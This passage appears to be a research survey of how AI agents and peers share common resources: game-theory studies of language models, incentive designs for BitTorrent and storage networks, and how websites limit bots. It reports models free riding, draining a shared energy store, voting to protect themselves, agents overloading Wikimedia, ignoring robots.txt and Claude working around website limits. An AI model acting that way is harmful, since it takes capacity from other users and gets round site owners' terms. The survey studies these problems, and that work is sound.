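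o1-mini failed to cooperate out of selfishness. Its stated reasoning was that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff, and its groups eventually stopped contributing altogether. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini seemed rigid rather than greedy, since it gave about the same amount whatever happened.

The table also shows that o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, which is evidence against reasoning itself making models selfish. The comparison is uncertain because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort.

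The models rarely used punishment. People punished 1.66 times for each reward they gave, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward transfers payoff one-for-one between members and takes nothing from a free rider. The most cooperative models managed without punishment because none of their copies free rode, so we can infer little from their success about how they would deal with a strategic client.

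### What makes selfish models cooperate?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models defect whether or not they reason first. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. The models played four games in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions:

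- The prisoner's dilemma pays 2 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner nothing.
- The public goods game has three players and multiplies their contributions by 1.5.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between $2 and $5. If the claims differ, both players get the lower amount, but $2 then moves from the higher claimant to the lower one. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other.
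- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

In a single round with no further rules, all the recent models defected, usually every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, and even it free rode in about 80% of public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms that could make cooperation worthwhile:

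- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees its partners' last three rounds. A fuller version adds the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- With mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everybody knows. It might cooperate if all of them delegate and defect otherwise.
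- With contracts, players agree on binding payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, each model drafted a proposal and the players voted on which one to use. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everybody defects) to 100 (everybody cooperates).

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
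| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Reputation, fuller | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Reputation, simple | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

#### Why contracts worked

A good contract makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does, so a player doesn't need to trust its partner or predict its move. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects while its partner cooperates has to give the partner 2 points. If the partner cooperates, defecting brings 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating brings 2. If the partner defects, cooperating brings 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting brings 1.

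The models were good at writing such contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case. The players needed only one good proposal, and they nearly always accepted the winner. Mediation did less well, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate even when delegating would have benefited them.

Contracts benefited some models more than others. On the same scale, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, because other players paid it. Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", averaged only 56.

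#### Why reputation did worse than repetition

Under the reputation mechanism, Claude, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 defected between 50% and 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, when nobody had a record yet. Only the two versions of Gemini cooperated more. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 also often started by defecting in these games when they would meet the same partners again.

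Early defections had lasting effects, because models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a player that had just defected. Models also cooperated less with players that had cooperated in the previous round than with players that had no record. The two Gemini versions earned the least of the six models under both forms of reputation, as one would expect if others took advantage of their early cooperation.

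In repeated play with the same partners, a player that retaliates may restore cooperation and benefit from it later, but when partners change every round, mostly strangers benefit. Under reputation, players also had more to interpret, and 58% of their recorded justifications mentioned uncertainty about what the others would do. The fuller records made cooperation even rarer.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain full cooperation among entirely selfish players. For repetition and reputation, the proof assumes that future rounds are likely enough. But universal defection is also stable, and under reputation the models mostly ended up close to it. I would call this a failure of coordination, since the players were selfish under every mechanism. The result is bad news for schemes in which websites or peers share records of agents' past behaviour.

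### What happens when users copy the winners?

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who switch to whichever model earns the most. Scores rose to 99 or 100 with repetition, mediation or contracts, because models that cooperated badly lost their users. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the score fell from 7 to 2.

Cooperation is less promising in large anonymous groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. The assistants cannot identify or talk to one another, and if too many use the service heavily, it slows down for all of them. To study such cases, Willis and colleagues asked three models to write strategies for simple games and turn them into code. Some prompts asked for selfish strategies and others for collective ones.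 Each program received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

When simulated users copied whoever earned more, selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups, and total payoffs fell. Group size matters because contributions in this version of the public goods game are doubled and split equally, so a player gets back half of what it gives in a group of four but about 3% in a group of 64. In a large group, a single defection also barely changes the number of cooperators the others see, so they have little reason to respond.

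The prompts asked for selfish or collective strategies, so these results do not show which kind models would write by default. But they show that a model's good behaviour may not last if users can choose a less considerate alternative that serves them better.

### Draining a shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies four copies of a model that share an electricity store. Each agent has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so together they are 11 kWh short. They can draw this from the store, which refills fastest when half full. They can also switch off some appliances or add their daytime surplus to the store. The prompt tells each agent to keep its own electricity running and warns that heavy use can reduce future capacity for the whole group. The agents cannot communicate.

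The study varied how fast the store could refill. The table shows how far below half full it was, averaged over 24 rounds.

| Fastest possible refill per round | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents did not drain the store when it could cover their needs, but in the scarcest condition they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. An empty store cannot refill by itself, so the same agents then had to rely on costly grid power.

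Selfishness alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish but rational users would preserve the store if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would drain it at 90%. The models' results were much closer to the 90% case. The models may have planned poorly, misunderstood how the store refills or failed to coordinate, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these causes. Greater reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10%, which suggests that poor foresight caused much of it, but did not significantly change the results for GPT or Grok.

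*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that coordination matters. The researchers ran GovSim without communication and changed only the instructions on how to reason. Agents that tried to predict one another gained a total of 207 units, while agents that each worked out a fair division of the resource from the shared situation and their own role gained 400. Identical agents tend to reason the same way and so make the same choice at the same moment. Thousands of copies of one model that all retry a busy server after the same delay could overload it, even if none of them is greedy.

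### Agents that write their own laws

Rehm's agents could try to solve such problems by making laws. In each round, they could propose a short computer program that limited catches, moved money or expelled a member. Software tested each proposal, and a majority vote made it law. Rehm compared three fisheries by the share of runs in which the fish stock lasted and nobody starved.

| Fishery | Without laws | With laws |
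|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for all five agents | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole run | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Eventually too few for five | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first fishery is promising but not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the poorest fishery, the lake eventually yields 28 units a round, but the agents need 35, so at least one agent has to leave unless the group has saved enough.

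The agents proposed the solution, expelling an agent, but rarely voted for it. Across all three fisheries, about 17% of proposals would have expelled an agent named on the ballot, and only 1.6% of those passed. Rehm then tested one expulsion law in repeated votes. It won approval 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent that would leave at once, and 55% of the time when the law would expel some agent in a later crisis.

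Self-interest was part of the reason. One Qwen model voted for its own bill 85% of the time if the bill turned out to expel another agent, but only 3% of the time if it expelled the model itself. The agents had enough foresight to draft the laws, but failed mainly at reaching a collective decision. When one agent could pass laws alone, every expulsion went through, but only 15% of runs succeeded. Extended reasoning raised success to 27.5%, and so did a starting reserve of 100 units, which the agents could share out instead of expelling anybody.

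### How closely do these games resemble internet protocols?

The public goods game is the best match for TCP. In CoopEval, repeating this game brought models only a third of the way to full cooperation, even with just three players who could see one another's moves. Real links have more senders, and they are usually anonymous, so models seeking speed for themselves would probably cooperate even less there.

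The fishery is a weaker match for shared internet resources. A congested link recovers soon after senders slow down, so sharing it takes restraint but little foresight. A small website also recovers when crawlers leave, unless its owner gives up and takes it offline. Willis and colleagues cite a case where AI crawlers competing for training data accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline.

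Contracts and mediation, the most successful mechanisms in CoopEval, are also the hardest to provide on the internet. Contracts need somebody to enforce the payments, and mediation needs a third party that every player trusts. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that are controlled by one organisation or share a platform with agreed rules from agents in open environments with no central authority. A company or platform could enforce contracts, but agents in an open environment would often have to rely on repetition and reputation, which did less well in CoopEval.

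Games also give agents information that they would lack in ordinary work. The prompt usually contains the exact rules and payoffs, so a model can calculate that it would gain by defecting. An agent downloading files isn't given the payoffs. It might never notice that it could gain by defecting, or it might defect without realising that anybody else loses. The models may also recognise a famous game and repeat the textbook answer. Tewolde and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with neutral labels, but the models still did best in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly because their training data contained so much about it.

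Small changes to a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Rehm found that one sentence could change how often agents approved their own removal, from 2.5% of the time to 91%. GPT-4o free rode in most of CoopEval's public goods games, where the prompt told it to maximise its own points. It never did so in the games run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where it had no stated goal and could join a group with sanctions. A result from one game therefore describes how a model behaves under particular instructions, and a user's request to "finish as fast as possible" is another such instruction. Many of the newer experiments used small, cheap models, which may plan less well than the strongest ones.

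The most important difference is that agents in these games know that others share the resource. On the internet, an agent that speeds up its download by opening twenty connections to a library's server doesn't see the student whose page fails to load. Claude's workarounds on real websites come closer to this, but Anthropic did not set them up as an experiment, so there is no comparison with cases where the harm was easier to see.

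In a more realistic experiment, researchers could ask an agent to download 5,000 documents from a small archive by noon. The archive would ask visitors on its help page to use one connection each, but its server would accept twenty. Simulated readers would use the same server, and the researchers would record their waiting times. In one version the agent would see nothing about these readers, in another it would find a notice about them on the help page, and in a third the user's request would mention them. If agents slowed down only in the last two versions, the problem would be ignorance, and clearer signals might solve it. If they used all twenty connections every time, the archive would need to enforce a limit on its server.

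## Which exchange protocols make cheating unprofitable?

Peers who trade directly with one another have no server to limit what they do. Levin describes two ways to guarantee cooperation among them. One is to lock down the software so that users cannot deviate, as Skype did with a secret protocol. The other is to change the exchange so that users do best by cooperating. Locked software prevents people from improving the protocol and often needs a trusted authority to approve each program. Incentives also suit AI agents better, because they still work when a participant writes its own client.

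### Rewarding peers in proportion to what they send

*BitTorrent is an Auction* models each peer's upload bandwidth as the prize in an auction held every ten seconds. Other peers bid by sending data, and the highest bidders win equal shares. A peer does best by bidding just enough to come last among the winners, rather than by cooperating in every round as it would against tit-for-tat. The BitTyrant client is designed to bid this way.

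As a remedy, Levin and his co-authors propose PropShare, a client that gives each peer a share of its bandwidth proportional to what that peer sent. Suppose a peer has 60 KB/s to give and receives bids of 30, 20 and 10 KB/s from A, B and C. The table compares PropShare with an auction that splits the bandwidth equally between the top two bidders. It omits optimistic unchoking.

| A's bid | A receives under an equal split | A receives under proportional shares |
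|---|---|---|
| 30 KB/s | 30 KB/s | 30 KB/s |
| 11 KB/s | 30 KB/s | 60 × 11/41 = 16 KB/s |

Under the equal split, A saves 19 KB/s of upload without losing any download speed. Under proportional shares, the same cut loses A 14 KB/s of download. A peer that values upload and download equally would still benefit from the cut. In the model, peers care only about download speed and users choose their own upload limits, so it doesn't cover a company like Meta, which limited its uploads for legal reasons.

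#### Why extra identities gain nothing from one neighbour

Now suppose that A can send 42 KB/s. Under the equal split, A gets 30 KB/s as one bidder. If A poses as two bidders that send 21 KB/s each, both outbid B and A gets all 60 KB/s. Under proportional shares, A gets 60 × 42/72 = 35 KB/s as one bidder. If it poses as two, each gets 17.5 KB/s, so A's total is still 35 KB/s.

In general, if a neighbour has *B* to give, the other peers send it *y*, and A's identities send it *C* in total, A receives:

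*B* × *C*/(*C* + *y*)

The number of identities does not appear in the formula. In practice, extra identities would leave A slightly worse off, because each one has to send its own protocol messages.

This proof covers a single neighbour that follows PropShare and assumes that A's total bid and everyone else's bids stay fixed. In a whole network, A's identities can trade with different neighbours, which changes how other peers divide their bandwidth. *Tight incentive analysis of Sybil attacks against the market equilibrium* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proved that a Sybil attack on this kind of exchange can at most double what the attacker receives, and that no smaller bound holds for every network.

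Proportional shares also make collusion harder to sustain. If A, B and C agree to send only 3, 2 and 1 KB/s, they still receive 30, 20 and 10. But an outsider that sends 30 KB/s then gets 50 of the 60 KB/s, leaving the group 10. Under the equal split, one outsider can take only one of the two places, so the group keeps the other.

#### How PropShare performed

A peer could sometimes do better than following PropShare by ignoring neighbours that offer a poor return. To do this perfectly, it would need to know each neighbour's capacity and the bids it receives. In Levin and colleagues' simulations, a peer with all this information improved its speed by less than 1%.

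PropShare beat the ordinary client in 20 of 21 live swarms. BitTyrant was often faster than PropShare, as the researchers expected. The next test, on about 110 PlanetLab computers, placed one client among peers that all used the same software. The table gives that client's average download time.

| | Everyone else uses BitTyrant | Everyone else uses PropShare |
|---|---|---|
| **One BitTyrant client** | 87 s | 109 s |
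| **One PropShare client** | 71 s | 107 s |

BitTyrant gained nothing against PropShare, although the two-second difference is well within the variation between runs. A swarm in which everyone used PropShare was slower than one in which everyone used BitTyrant, so the stronger incentives reduced speed.

PropShare leaves another way to cheat. Suppose peer A has two neighbours that both want pieces from it. If A gives them different pieces, they can trade with each other and need A less. A therefore does better by hiding some of its pieces and revealing the same ones to both. When every peer in an experiment did this, downloads took 12% longer on average.

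### Trading block by block

A peer can also limit its losses by counting the blocks it exchanges with each partner. *BitTorrent is an Auction* describes a scheme by Jun and Ahamad in which a peer keeps uploading to a partner until it has given *k* more blocks than it has received. The scheme, which has no optimistic unchoking, punishes free riders more than BitTorrent does, but the average download takes longer.

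The share of a file that a free rider can still take depends on the file's size. BitTorrent blocks are usually 16 KB. If *k* is 2, a free rider that finds 250 peers can collect 500 blocks, or about 8 MB, without uploading anything. That is two thirds of a 12 MB file but only 0.2% of a 4 GB film. The limit disappears if a free rider can start a new account under a new name.

Setting *k* to zero would stop free riding entirely, but then nobody could make the first move. Newcomers have a harder problem because they have no blocks to offer. Levin and his co-authors suggest letting a newcomer earn its first block by delivering it:

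1. An established peer, A, encrypts a block and sends it to the newcomer.
2. The newcomer forwards the block to B, one of A's regular partners. Meanwhile, B sends A an encrypted block in return.
3. B checks the forwarded block against a fingerprint from A and confirms that it arrived.
4. A gives the newcomer and B the key to its block, and B gives A the key to the other one.

The newcomer uploads as much as it downloads from the start, so BitThief's method of collecting gifts would no longer work. But the newcomer has to trust A to hand over the key.

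Strict reciprocity can also be fragile. FOX, another design that Levin worked on, arranges peers so that each can punish those who fail to pass on data. Li, Clement and colleagues (2006) object in *BAR Gossip* that this relies on the threat of mutual destruction. One malicious or broken peer that the threat doesn't deter can bring down the whole system.

### How BAR Gossip makes cheating provable

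BAR Gossip distributes live video among the three types of participant that Aiyer and colleagues distinguish: altruistic, rational and Byzantine. The broadcaster sends each small chunk of video to a few viewers chosen at random, and viewers trade for the chunks they lack before a deadline. A trade has four steps:

1. **Choosing a partner.** A viewer's digital signature determines whom it may contact in that round. The partner can check the choice, so a selfish viewer cannot seek out extra partners.
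2. **Comparing lists.** Each viewer states which chunks it has. The first sends a fingerprint of its list before it sees the other's, so it can't change the list to suit its partner.
3. **Swapping locked data.** They send each other equal numbers of encrypted chunks, with a signed description of the contents.
4. **Swapping keys.** Each sends the key that unlocks its chunks.

Every message in the second and third steps is signed and contains a fingerprint of the previous one. If a viewer promises ten chunks and sends garbage, its signed messages prove that it cheated. In every round, an auditor working for the broadcaster orders randomly chosen viewers to hand over anything they suspect is proof of cheating. All replies are the same size and the auditor treats silence as misbehaviour, so a viewer saves nothing by covering for a cheat. The broadcaster then stops sending video to proven cheats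 and tells everyone else to avoid them.

Signatures cannot prove that a viewer withheld its key, because the network might have lost the message. The partner therefore keeps asking, and the repeated requests use up the bandwidth the viewer hoped to save.

Li and colleagues prove that neither side can gain by deviating from such a trade if both are rational and consider each trade separately. Viewers who have fallen behind have little to trade, so a second procedure lets them send junk in return for useful chunks. The junk is larger than real data, so cheating with it uses more upload bandwidth. In tests, a viewer that sent junk whenever it could used 317 kbit/s of upload, compared with 300 kbit/s for one that sent useful data when it had any. These tests are weaker evidence than a proof because Li and colleagues compared only six strategies.

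In simulations with 250 viewers, those who followed the protocol received almost all of the video even when everyone else was selfish. They still received more than 93% of it on time when 20% of viewers were Byzantine, or when 40% colluded by sharing chunks privately. When half of the viewers colluded, delivery fell to 93%, which Li and colleagues consider unusable.

These results also depend on the strong assumptions that each viewer has only one identity, signs up before the broadcast and stays until the end. Everyone also has to trust the auditor, because it holds every viewer's private key.

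### Do ratio rules work?

To keep members uploading after their downloads finish, many private communities expel those whose sharing ratio (total upload divided by total download) falls too low.

Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues, in *Public and private BitTorrent communities*, measured 508,269 peers in five communities in late 2009.

| Community | Main rule | Median download speed | Median time spent seeding | Seeds per downloader |
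|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay | None | 333 kbit/s | 1.8 hours | 3 |
| EZTV | None | 294 kbit/s | 4.7 hours | 7 |
| TVTorrents | Uploads earn credit for downloads | 1,362 kbit/s | 17.9 hours | 105 |
| TorrentLeech | Ratio of at least 0.4 | 1,030 kbit/s | 16.8 hours | 25 |
| PolishTracker | Ratio of at least 0.55 | 1,331 kbit/s | 20.2 hours | 64 |

Members of the private communities seeded for much longer, and their median downloads were three to five times as fast. The exact rule seemed to matter little. About two hours after a file appeared in TVTorrents, nearly all data came from seeds, so tit-for-tat hardly mattered. Some of the difference may be due to who joins. All three communities required an invitation, and people who seek one out may have faster connections and more interest in sharing.

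The rules can also punish members who are willing to upload. Every byte that one member downloads is a byte that another uploads, so not everyone can have a high ratio. Suppose that ten members each download 10 GB and three of them upload 25 GB each. The other seven can upload only 25 GB in total, which gives them an average ratio of 0.36. If the minimum were 0.7, most of the seven would face expulsion, even if they were willing to upload all day. Tribler's *BitTorrent or BitCrunch* calls such a shortage a "credit squeeze".

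Jia, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *User behaviors in private BitTorrent communities*, studied how this competition affects members of CHDBits, a community with a minimum ratio of 0.7. The median member had spent 70 days downloading and 1,100 days seeding, counting each file separately. Much of that seeding was wasted, because 80% of active swarms had nobody downloading. Members who seeded for longer did not necessarily upload more.

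Some members did much better under the same rules. Jia and colleagues use the term "gamers" for members who spent less time seeding than downloading. Their ratios were low but high enough to avoid expulsion, and they could upload about ten times as fast as the others. Jia and colleagues suggest that gamers joined swarms early, when many people still wanted the file. This breaks no rule, but it cannot work for everyone. If all members rushed to each new file, many would be downloading unwanted files just to earn credit, and later arrivals would find nobody to upload to.

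Many communities sometimes let members download certain files without lowering their ratios. Jia and colleagues warn that strategic members may wait for these offers. They propose instead that a download should automatically count less against a member's ratio as the number of seeds per downloader rises.

### Can a community trust its records?

Members' own software reports the figures used to calculate their ratios, so members can inflate their ratios by reporting uploads they never made. Amanshauser (2009), in *On the detection of cheating on private BitTorrent trackers*, tested two ways to catch them. One checks whether the figures within a swarm are consistent. If members report 140 GB of uploads but only 100 GB of downloads, somebody is probably lying. The other compares members' activity across several swarms, which can help identify who is lying.

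Signed receipts avoid much of this detective work. *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* (Wicht, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the receiver signs a receipt for each piece, and the community credits only uploads that have receipts. Like the unpredictable numbers that stop TCP receivers from lying, the receipts provide evidence, so nobody has to rely on a peer's claim. With pieces of typical size, they add less than 5% overhead to a transfer.

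However, a receipt proves only that another account signed it. A member could open a second account and have it sign a receipt for 100 GB that nobody sent. The second account's ratio would collapse, but the member could abandon that account. Invitations help because they make second accounts hard to get.

They also make it hard for honest people to start again. When police shut down OiNK, a music-sharing community, in 2007, its members lost the ratios they had earned, and many of the communities that replaced it were invitation-only. Wicht and colleagues propose keeping the records on a blockchain so that members could take them to a new community. But cheats would then have a reason to put more effort into faking a record, since they could use it in more communities.

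Shared scores can use more than a simple ratio and account for who vouches for whom. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) shows that such scores can be open to "strongly-beneficial" Sybil attacks. Earlier work had found that some scores resist these attacks if they are asymmetric, meaning that each participant calculates them from its own point of view. Stannat and colleagues propose stricter requirements. The chains of real service that Feldman and colleagues used follow the same idea, but they leave newcomers with no score until somebody risks dealing with them.

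### Paying for proven service

Payment lets people trade even when the buyer has nothing else to offer or they do not expect to meet again, but the buyer still needs a way to check that the seller delivered. In Filecoin, a storage network with its own currency, clients pay providers to keep files. Each provider first proves that it has made a separate encoded copy, which would take too long to recreate on demand. Otherwise, one provider could pose as three, store a single copy and collect three payments. About once a day, the provider must then answer questions about randomly chosen parts of the data, and it loses part of its deposit if it fails.

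Random checks can catch small amounts of cheating without reading the whole file. Suppose a provider deletes 1% of the data and each daily check covers ten random parts. The provider has a 90% chance of passing on any one day (0.99^10), but only a 5% chance of passing every day for a month. The deposit then works much like the penalties in contracts that language models wrote for one another.

A proof of storage does not show that the data are useful. Providers also earn newly created coins in proportion to the storage they prove, so they can profit by filling disks with junk. Filecoin responded by giving ten times as much weight to data from clients vetted by people, which brought back some of the human judgement that proofs were supposed to replace. A proof also does not guarantee that a provider will return a file promptly when its owner asks.

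A payment system is easier on newcomers than a ratio rule if they have money. A client can buy storage on its first day without any track record, but a new provider needs a deposit before it can earn anything. Levin also points out that many decentralised systems lack money, a trusted auctioneer or an escrow service.

### What these designs require, and what it costs

The designs share four requirements, though few of them meet all four.

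| Requirement | Example | General cost | Cost to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable contribution | Signed receipts, storage proofs | Extra computation, and participants may aim at the measure instead of the purpose | They have no record to show |
| Small steps | Trading one block at a time | More messages and sometimes slower downloads | They have nothing to trade at first |
| Costly identities | Invitations, deposits | Fewer people join | They pay before they benefit |
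| Provable deviation | BAR Gossip's signed messages | Often a trusted auditor, and less privacy | They must register before taking part |

The more a user can gain from extra identities, the more those identities must cost. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) states that, in one type of large market, the cost of maintaining extra identities must grow at least as fast as the gain from them. PropShare needs only a low cost because users gain little from extra identities, while a community that gives each new account free downloads needs a much higher one.

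### Would they hold if every participant optimised?

Proofs of cheating should remain the most effective protection, since they don't depend on users running unmodified software. A capable optimiser has no reason to send garbage data if its own signature will get it expelled. The learner in SquirRL similarly mined honestly below the point where selfish mining became profitable.

PropShare looks promising, but it was tested against strategies that people had thought of. Levin and his co-authors also studied how peers divide bandwidth and how they reveal pieces as separate problems, and left open how the two interact. SquirRL found its new attack by combining two mechanisms like these. A good test would be to let a learning agent control both choices in a swarm of PropShare clients and measure how much it gained.

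Ratio rules would probably do worst. They worked while most members seeded patiently and a minority exploited the rules. If every member had an agent that watched for new files and joined within seconds, joining early would no longer give anyone an advantage, and the agents would compete to upload files that few people wanted.

Collusion is the hardest problem for all of these designs. BAR Gossip assumes that selfish viewers ignore messages from outside the protocol, because somebody would have to persuade them to install other software and trust it. Agents could write that software in minutes, and agents from the same vendor would have less reason to distrust one another. If they made up half the audience, they could share the video privately and leave the other viewers with an unusable stream.

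## How can websites enforce their terms on automated visitors?

A BitTorrent peer can stop uploading to a partner that gives nothing back. A website owner can withhold only the site's pages, so enforcing terms means refusing automated visitors, charging them or slowing them down.

### Why sites have started to act

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has published unusually detailed figures on the load bots put on its servers. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, report that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because programs were collecting pictures for AI models. This left less capacity for sudden surges in human traffic. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of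 a 1980 debate, and some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour.

Bots also cost Wikimedia more per page than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but bots read everything, and requests for obscure pages have to travel to a core data centre, which is more expensive. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of this expensive traffic, or roughly three and a half times as much per page view as people.

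A contributor to *The Signpost*, the Wikipedia newspaper that reprinted these figures, objected that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so even a considerate company had no better way to get them than scraping. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that Wikimedia does offer in bulk. He said their operators probably prefer one tool that works on every site.

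Wikimedia's rules ask bots that download media to use at most two connections and 25 Mbit/s. If its 144 million files averaged 4 MB each, a crawler that followed the rules would need almost six years to download them. A company that wants the files sooner therefore has a strong reason to exceed these limits.

In March 2026 Wikimedia began enforcing terms it had previously only asked automated visitors to follow. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) announces low limits on anonymous requests to its APIs, the interfaces through which programs fetch data, and higher limits for programs that identify themselves. About a third of API requests were unidentified at the time.

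AI agents have since added to the load. TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* reports that OpenAI's agents sent millions of requests through Wikimedia's public API. Wikimedia says this traffic may have helped cause a partial outage of its Wikidata Query Service in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

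Package registries, the free online libraries from which programmers' tools download ready-made code, have a similar problem. In the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), eight organisations, including those behind the main Python and Rust registries, complain that a few donors pay for a service that large companies use heavily without contributing. Companies' automated systems often download the same package repeatedly instead of keeping a copy, and the organisations warn that AI agents are adding to this waste.

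The registries' follow-up, OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), forecasts more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, or over a billion an hour. If the registries' total bill were $10 million a year, each download would cost a ten-thousandth of a cent, so no single user would have reason to notice the expense.

It is hard to tell how much of this growth comes from AI. The OpenJS Foundation puts the 2025 total at close to 10 trillion too, so downloads may not have risen much. The change in uploads is clearer. The Python registry gained 130,000 new packages in 2025, about 360 a day, and nearly 900 a day in 2026. The registries now want commercial users to pay while individuals keep free access.

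Smaller institutions report the same pressure. In an Engelberg Center survey of online cultural collections, 39 of 43 respondents had seen traffic rise, and 27 of them blamed bots collecting AI training data. The center warns that people with bot problems were more likely to reply.

Estimates of how fast AI bot traffic is growing across the web vary. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reports data from the company 51Degrees showing that visits from AI bots rose by more than 60% in a year. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026) says that traffic from AI bots and crawlers almost quadrupled in 2025, while total internet traffic grew by 19%.

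### Blocking at the network edge

Many site owners leave blocking to a reverse proxy, a service such as Cloudflare whose computers stand between visitors and the site's own server. It works as follows:

1. The owner changes the site's address record so that every request reaches the proxy first.
2. The proxy examines the name the visitor gives, its internet address and sometimes how its browser behaves.
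3. If the visitor looks like an unwanted bot, the proxy sends back an error, a puzzle or a fake page. The site's own server never has to deal with the request.
4. Otherwise, the proxy delivers the page.

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested both robots.txt and blocking. For six months they ran two small sites whose robots.txt files banned AI crawlers. Nine AI crawlers visited on their own, and seven obeyed the ban. The researchers then asked apps in ChatGPT's store to open the banned pages. The apps used 23 third-party fetchers. Twenty of these never opened robots.txt, and only one properly obeyed it. A site that wants to keep such fetchers out has to block them.

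To measure how many sites block AI crawlers, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024 with a tool that identified itself first as an ordinary Chrome browser and then as two of Anthropic's crawlers. About 14% of the sites (1,433) served the browser but refused the crawlers. Only 35 of these sites also restricted the two crawlers by name in robots.txt, so surveys of robots.txt alone miss most of this blocking.

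They also examined Cloudflare's one-click option for blocking AI bots. Cloudflare did not publish a list of the bots the option covered, so they sent requests to their own site under more than 600 names. The option blocked 17 AI bots but let others through, including Apple's crawler and OpenAI's search crawler. An owner who turned it on could easily have overestimated the site's protection. Of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting they could determine, 5.7% had turned the option on. Cloudflare has since made blocking the default for some bots on new sites.

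Blocking works well against a bot that gives its real name but ignores robots.txt, as ByteDance's crawler did in these tests. It is much weaker against bots that pose as people. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that Wikimedia found it had counted many such bots as human readers in May and June 2025.

Blocking also fails when one crawler serves two purposes. Google uses the same crawler for search and AI training, so a site that blocks it also disappears from Google's search results. An owner who wants to refuse only training has to ask, through robots.txt or the shared training opt-out, and owners who depend on Google's search traffic have little power to enforce that request.

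The owner has to pay fees or spend time on settings. A proxy also protects only the sites that use it. If somebody copies an artist's picture to another site, the artist's own blocking does not protect the copy.

### Signed requests

Refusing bots by name gives their operators a reason to use a false name, which takes no effort. As Petrillo and Müller write in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, "Anyone can pretend to be 'AIbot'." A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth lets a bot prove who runs it. The operator creates signatures with a private key, and anyone can check them with the linked public key.

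Suppose that OpenAI's agent wants a page from a newspaper. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, has published a sample of the agent's signed requests, which would work like this:

1. OpenAI keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a directory at a fixed address on chatgpt.com.
2. The agent's software lists the newspaper's domain name, the current time, an expiry time one hour later, a fingerprint of the key, a random number and the label "web-bot-auth".
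3. It signs this list with the private key and attaches the signature to the request, along with a line that names chatgpt.com.
4. The newspaper's server, or its proxy, gets the public key from the directory and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the domain name or the times, the check fails.
5. The server now knows whose agent is asking, and the newspaper's own rules determine whether to send the page.

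The random number helps servers stop others from reusing an agent's signature. The IETF's early draft *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2025) requires agents to sign the site's domain name but not the address of the page. Somebody who obtained a signed request could therefore reuse its signature for other pages on the same site until the signature expired. A server can prevent this by accepting each random number only once, much as TCP senders can stop receivers from claiming packets twice.

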